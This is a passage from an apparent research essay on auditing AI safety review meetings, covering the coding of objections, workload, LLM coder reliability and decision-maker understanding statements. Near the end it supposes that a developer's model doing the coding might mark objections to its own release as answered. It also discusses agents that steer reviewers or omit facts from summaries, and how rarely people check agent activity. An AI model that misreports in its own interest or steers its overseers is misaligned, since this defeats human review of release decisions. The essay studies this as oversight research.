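| 3 | The tester says that longer attempts would take another week | Evidence | Reply | 2 |
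| 4 | The chair suggests running them after the release | Evidence | Propose | 2 |
| 5 | The tester agrees | Evidence | Accept | 4 |
| 6 | The policy lead says that the policy means breaking in reliably, and 3 of 20 isn't reliable | Threshold | Interpret | 1 |
| 7 | The security engineer points out that the plan set the limit at 2 of 20 | Threshold | Object | 6 |
| 8 | The chair says that the current safeguards are good anyway, and suggests accepting the risk | Decision | Propose | |
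| 9 | The policy lead agrees | Decision | Accept | 8 |
| 10 | The tester agrees | Decision | Accept | 8 |

The minutes read: "Network test reviewed. Risk accepted."

The coder marks moves 1 to 5, an exchange about the time limit, as deferred because the group postponed the longer test until after the decision it was supposed to inform. The coder marks moves 6 and 7, an exchange about the threshold, as dropped. The model had crossed the threshold set in the plan, and the policy lead proposed a stricter reading of the policy only after hearing the score. The security engineer raised both objections and never accepted the decision. The minutes contain no false statements, but they leave all of this out.

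Suppose the published report then says the model succeeded in only 3 of 20 attempts. The figure is correct, but the coded meeting would show that the report left out the two-hour limit and a colleague's reason for thinking it mattered.

The coding doesn't show that the company made the wrong decision. "Reliably" may be the better reading of the policy, and the safeguards may be as good as the chair thinks. A second coder could argue that move 8 answers move 7, since the limit hardly matters if the company already has the safeguards it would trigger. "Dropped" fits the definitions better, because nobody said whether the plan's limit still applied. But coders will disagree on cases like this, and here their choice determines whether one of the meeting's two objections counts as ignored.

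Fuller minutes would have preserved much of this without a recording. The Federal Reserve's minutes describe the range of views at a meeting and roughly how many people held each one. *Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) tested whether the minutes contain information that public economic data don't. Including a measure of disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the vote reduced the error in forecasts of US economic growth by 4 to 6 percent. The committee's own stated view of the risks did not improve the forecasts, and neither did a measure of disagreement taken from the verbatim transcripts, though the transcript measure covered fewer quarters. A company that refused to record its reviews could still keep minutes of this kind, but whoever wrote them would decide which objections to include.

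### How much work it would take

The meetings at the plastics company produced roughly 820 segments an hour, and Christensen estimated that transcribing an hour of talk takes seven to ten hours. If two coders each spent 30 seconds on every segment, which is a guess, they would need nearly 14 hours in total for each hour of meeting.

The total depends on how rare the most important code is. The table shows how much recording the researcher would need for 100 cases.

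| How often the code applies | Cases per hour | Recording needed | Transcription and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 segments | 8.2 | 12 hours | 250–290 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 segments | 0.8 | 122 hours | 2,500–2,900 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 segments | 0.16 | 610 hours | 12,600–14,400 hours |

Nobody knows where objections in safety reviews fall in this range. If they are as common as in the first row, two people could do the work in about a month. Reinterpreted thresholds are probably much rarer. If they occur in one in 1,000 segments, the work would take one person about a year and a half, and a company with three hours of review meetings a week would need about 41 weeks to produce the recordings. In the last row, recording alone would take nearly four years, and the company would probably have rewritten its review process by then.

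A hundred cases is a modest target, enough for only a rough estimate of how often objections are dropped. If half of 100 objections were dropped, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 40 to 60 percent. With 30 objections, it would run from 32 to 68 percent. Both ranges are too narrow because they assume the objections are independent, when they would come from the same few people and often concern the same model.

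Speech recognition software could do most of the transcription, leaving people to correct names, technical terms and overlapping speech. The coding would still take about 1,700 hours in the middle row, so a researcher would be tempted to automate that too, using a language model.

### Can a language model do the coding?

Language models have matched trained people reasonably well on fairly clear categories. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared two OpenAI models with human coding of recordings from physics education. After they adjusted the instructions, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes and moderate for a fourth.

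Careful instructions make a large difference to how well a model's codes match those of experts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 code interviews with 60 mathematics teachers and compared its codes with those of two experts. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.43 with a first draft of the instructions, and between 0.49 and 0.61 after the instructions were refined on other interviews. For one theme, the model agreed with the experts 93 percent of the time but kappa was only 0.20, a familiar problem with lopsided categories. Running the model ten times and taking the majority answer raised kappa to 0.49. The repeated runs also showed which cases the model coded inconsistently, so that a person could check them.

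A model may code well even when its agreement with people is low. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They measured overlap as the number of codes both coders gave a message, divided by the number that either gave. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. An education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them, and preferred each kind about equally often, choosing the person's coding 265 times and the model's 250 times.

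Despite the tie, the results differed greatly between codes. When coders disagreed about whether a teacher was adapting material to students at different levels, the expert upheld 86 percent of the people's uses of the code and only 27 percent of the models'. Teachers often didn't state this purpose, and the models applied the code where it didn't fit. On the code for planning an entire lesson, the people agreed with each other fairly well, but the expert upheld the models' uses more often, which suggests that two people can agree and both be wrong. These percentages come from few cases and one expert's opinion, so another expert might have sided with the people.

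Objections in a safety review are often implicit. "Did we ever get to the bottom of those failed runs?" could be a request for information or a polite way of saying that the evidence isn't good enough. A coder who knows the project may recognise the second meaning because the same engineer has asked twice before.

The closest test to a safety review used emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed whether new projects had succeeded. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, wrote six codes for the reasons people gave, such as whether a project followed Apache's policies. GPT-4o did well in a test on 120 emails. After it had coded all 3,149, one of the researchers checked 60 of its positive answers for each code. Between 8 percent and more than half were wrong, depending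 on the code, and the two rarest codes had the highest error rates.

The model often confused people arguing about whether a requirement should count with people using that requirement to judge a project. This mistake would directly affect the question about thresholds. In the invented meeting, it would mean confusing a claim that the limit should mean something else with a claim that 3 of 20 is above the limit.

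Dunivin and colleagues reduced these errors by asking the model to recheck each positive answer against a description of its usual mistakes. The model's score for the code with the largest share of mistakes rose from 0.55 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. But the model rechecked only positive answers, so this step could remove false objections but could not find any it had missed.

To miss as few objections as possible, a researcher can tell the model to flag anything that might be one and have people read what it flags. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes this approach to finding rare conversations in a large collection, and acknowledges that the exact number of relevant conversations the model screened out is unknown.

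For very rare codes, a spot check doesn't solve this problem. The 122 hours of meetings in the middle row of the workload table contain about 100,000 segments. If people read a random 1,000 of the unflagged segments and found no objections, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The model could then have missed about 300 objections, three times as many as the study was expected to find. People would have to read about 10,000 segments to reduce that to 30, which would take one person 83 hours at the same speed, still much less work than coding everything.

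Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best ones, so current error rates are probably lower. The same kinds of error are still worth planning for, especially because even a fairly accurate model can distort a comparison. Suppose it recognises an executive's blunt objections but misses a junior engineer's hesitant ones. The researcher would wrongly conclude that junior staff rarely object, and adding more meetings would make that conclusion look more certain.

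Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often coding by language models leads to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by producing a false one. Using only 100 texts coded by people kept the rate of false differences to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when the researchers mixed human and model codes without a statistical correction. A sample of 100 will miss many real differences, but a researcher accusing a company of ignoring its junior staff should worry more about reporting a false one.

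A model should probably transcribe the meetings, list the results people mention and flag possible objections, and people should decide what happened to each objection. People should also code several whole meetings without seeing the model's answers.

### Coding inside the company

A company might refuse to let the recordings leave its building but agree to publish counts of objections and their outcomes. It could report, for example, that staff raised 40 objections in a year, of which 22 were answered, 11 deferred and 7 dropped. Outsiders couldn't tell from these figures whether the seven dropped objections were trivial, or whether the company had counted a dismissive remark as an answer.

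The company would also have a strong interest in the result. Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among their models and a few rewordings of the instructions was enough to produce a false finding for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and to hide 98 percent of the real differences. A company could bias its results this way without lying, if it tried several sets of instructions and sincerely preferred the one that made its meetings look sensible.

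The usual protection is to fix the method in advance. Ortiz and Rodrigo recorded their measures and tests, with dates, before producing any forecasts, and reported every planned test, including one that failed. For one measure, they used a language model only to extract the views that the minutes attributed to groups of participants, and did the counting with fixed rules. A company could likewise publish its definitions, the exact model and the instructions before the first recording. It should also publish how many reviews it held and how many it recorded, since it could otherwise switch off the recorder for a difficult review.

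An embedded evaluator could then check the coding without taking any recordings away. The evaluator would recode a random sample of meetings and publish how often the results matched for each code. As far as is publicly known, no developer has yet given anyone the access to recordings that this would require. Without such a check, the counts would still be self-reported by the developer.

Using the developer's own model as the coder creates a further conflict of interest, because the meeting may be about whether that model or its successor is safe to release. A model with the goal of being released could mark objections to its release as answered. There is no public evidence that a model has done this, and a simpler bias is more likely, such as a tendency to rate its developer's reasoning as persuasive. But the review exists partly because the company isn't sure what goals its model has,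 so it shouldn't rely on the model's account of the review.

Using another company's model would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but it normally means sending secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can run on the developer's own computers. The best open-weight models are somewhat weaker, but this matters less if people make the final judgement about each objection. The researcher could also test whether a model treats objections to its own developer's products differently by mixing in invented excerpts like the one above. Human coders would already have agreed on the outcomes of these excerpts.

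### Review work outside the meetings

Even recordings of every meeting would miss objections that staff make in writing. The codes used for meetings would also work for comments on a shared document. The researcher would need the document's history as well as the final version, since the author can usually mark a comment as resolved and hide it without replying. Direct messages are more sensitive, because people use them for both work and private matters. The researcher could collect only the channels set up for a particular review and tell staff beforehand.

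Christensen had access to the plastics project's emails and product database as well as its meetings. A safety researcher would need similar access to avoid some simple mistakes. If the security engineer in the invented example had messaged the next day to say the longer test was no longer necessary, the deferred objection would look much less serious.

Work by AI agents is harder to follow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), estimates that people review less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity inside Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Most of the agents' activity is ordinary programming that nobody would discuss in a safety review, so the percentage alone isn't alarming. But agents also generate tests for new models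 and help to filter, summarise and analyse the results.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior people still decide whether to deploy a model. A recording would therefore capture them, but they may be discussing a summary that an agent wrote. If the agent had left out the two-hour limit, the security engineer might never have objected, and a coder would have found a calm meeting with no unanswered objections. To notice the omission, the researcher would have to compare the summary with the original test records, and there may be far too many of those for anyone to read.

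People may also approve whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced them. They suggest that companies test their reviewers by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays.

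Planting a flaw in the proposal would make the recordings more useful, because the researcher would know in advance that somebody ought to object. If nobody did, the reviewers probably missed the flaw or were afraid to mention it. If somebody did and the group approved the proposal anyway, the failure came later in the discussion. The final decision alone wouldn't show which of these happened. To avoid endangering a real release, the company could plant the flaw in a staged review of an old model, like the staged grant panels, though reviewers might be more careless when no release depended on their decision.

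### Asking decision-makers what they understand

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose examining the person who makes the decision instead of the meeting. They worry that developers are under pressure to move quickly and increasingly use AI to write their safety documents, so a company may have a polished argument for releasing a model without anyone there understanding that argument.

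Under one proposal, the decision-maker would write a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming to understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of another. For each of these, the decision-maker would have to show that they can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the reasoning, and say how it might need revising. If they rely on someone else's expertise, they would have to say why that trust is justified.

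In the statement, the decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. They record any unease about the argument too, which should prompt a search for facts that somebody left out to make it look tidier. One suggested question is whether the safety argument includes the views of experts who disagree or plays them down.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks, with team members playing the staff of an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI programming agent. Writing the statements made them admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the safety argument. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, such as defending the argument without help from an AI, but never gave them to anyone. The trial therefore shows that people can write these statements, but it doesn't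 establish whether the statements measure understanding.

Without those tests, the statement is a self-report, but recordings could check parts of it. In the invented meeting, the chair might list the length of the attempts as something they didn't fully understand but that didn't affect the decision. The recording would show that the security engineer had told the chair why it might matter, and that nobody had answered. If the chair instead claimed to know the strongest objections to the release, the researcher could compare the chair's list with the objections people raised.

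The comparison could also be unfair to the chair, who might have asked the engineer about the time limit after the meeting and received a good answer. People can also understand an argument without mentioning it. In those cases, the written statement would contain information missing from the recording. A statement from the security engineer would be even more valuable, because it could show whether the engineer's silence at the end meant agreement.

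Statements would be much cheaper than recordings and easier for a company to accept, though they too could end up in court. A company that won't allow recordings could start with statements, as long as it also ran the tests and let an outsider ask the questions. The answers would show what a decision-maker understood on the day of the test, but the outsider would still have to rely on the company's account of what colleagues had said before the decision.
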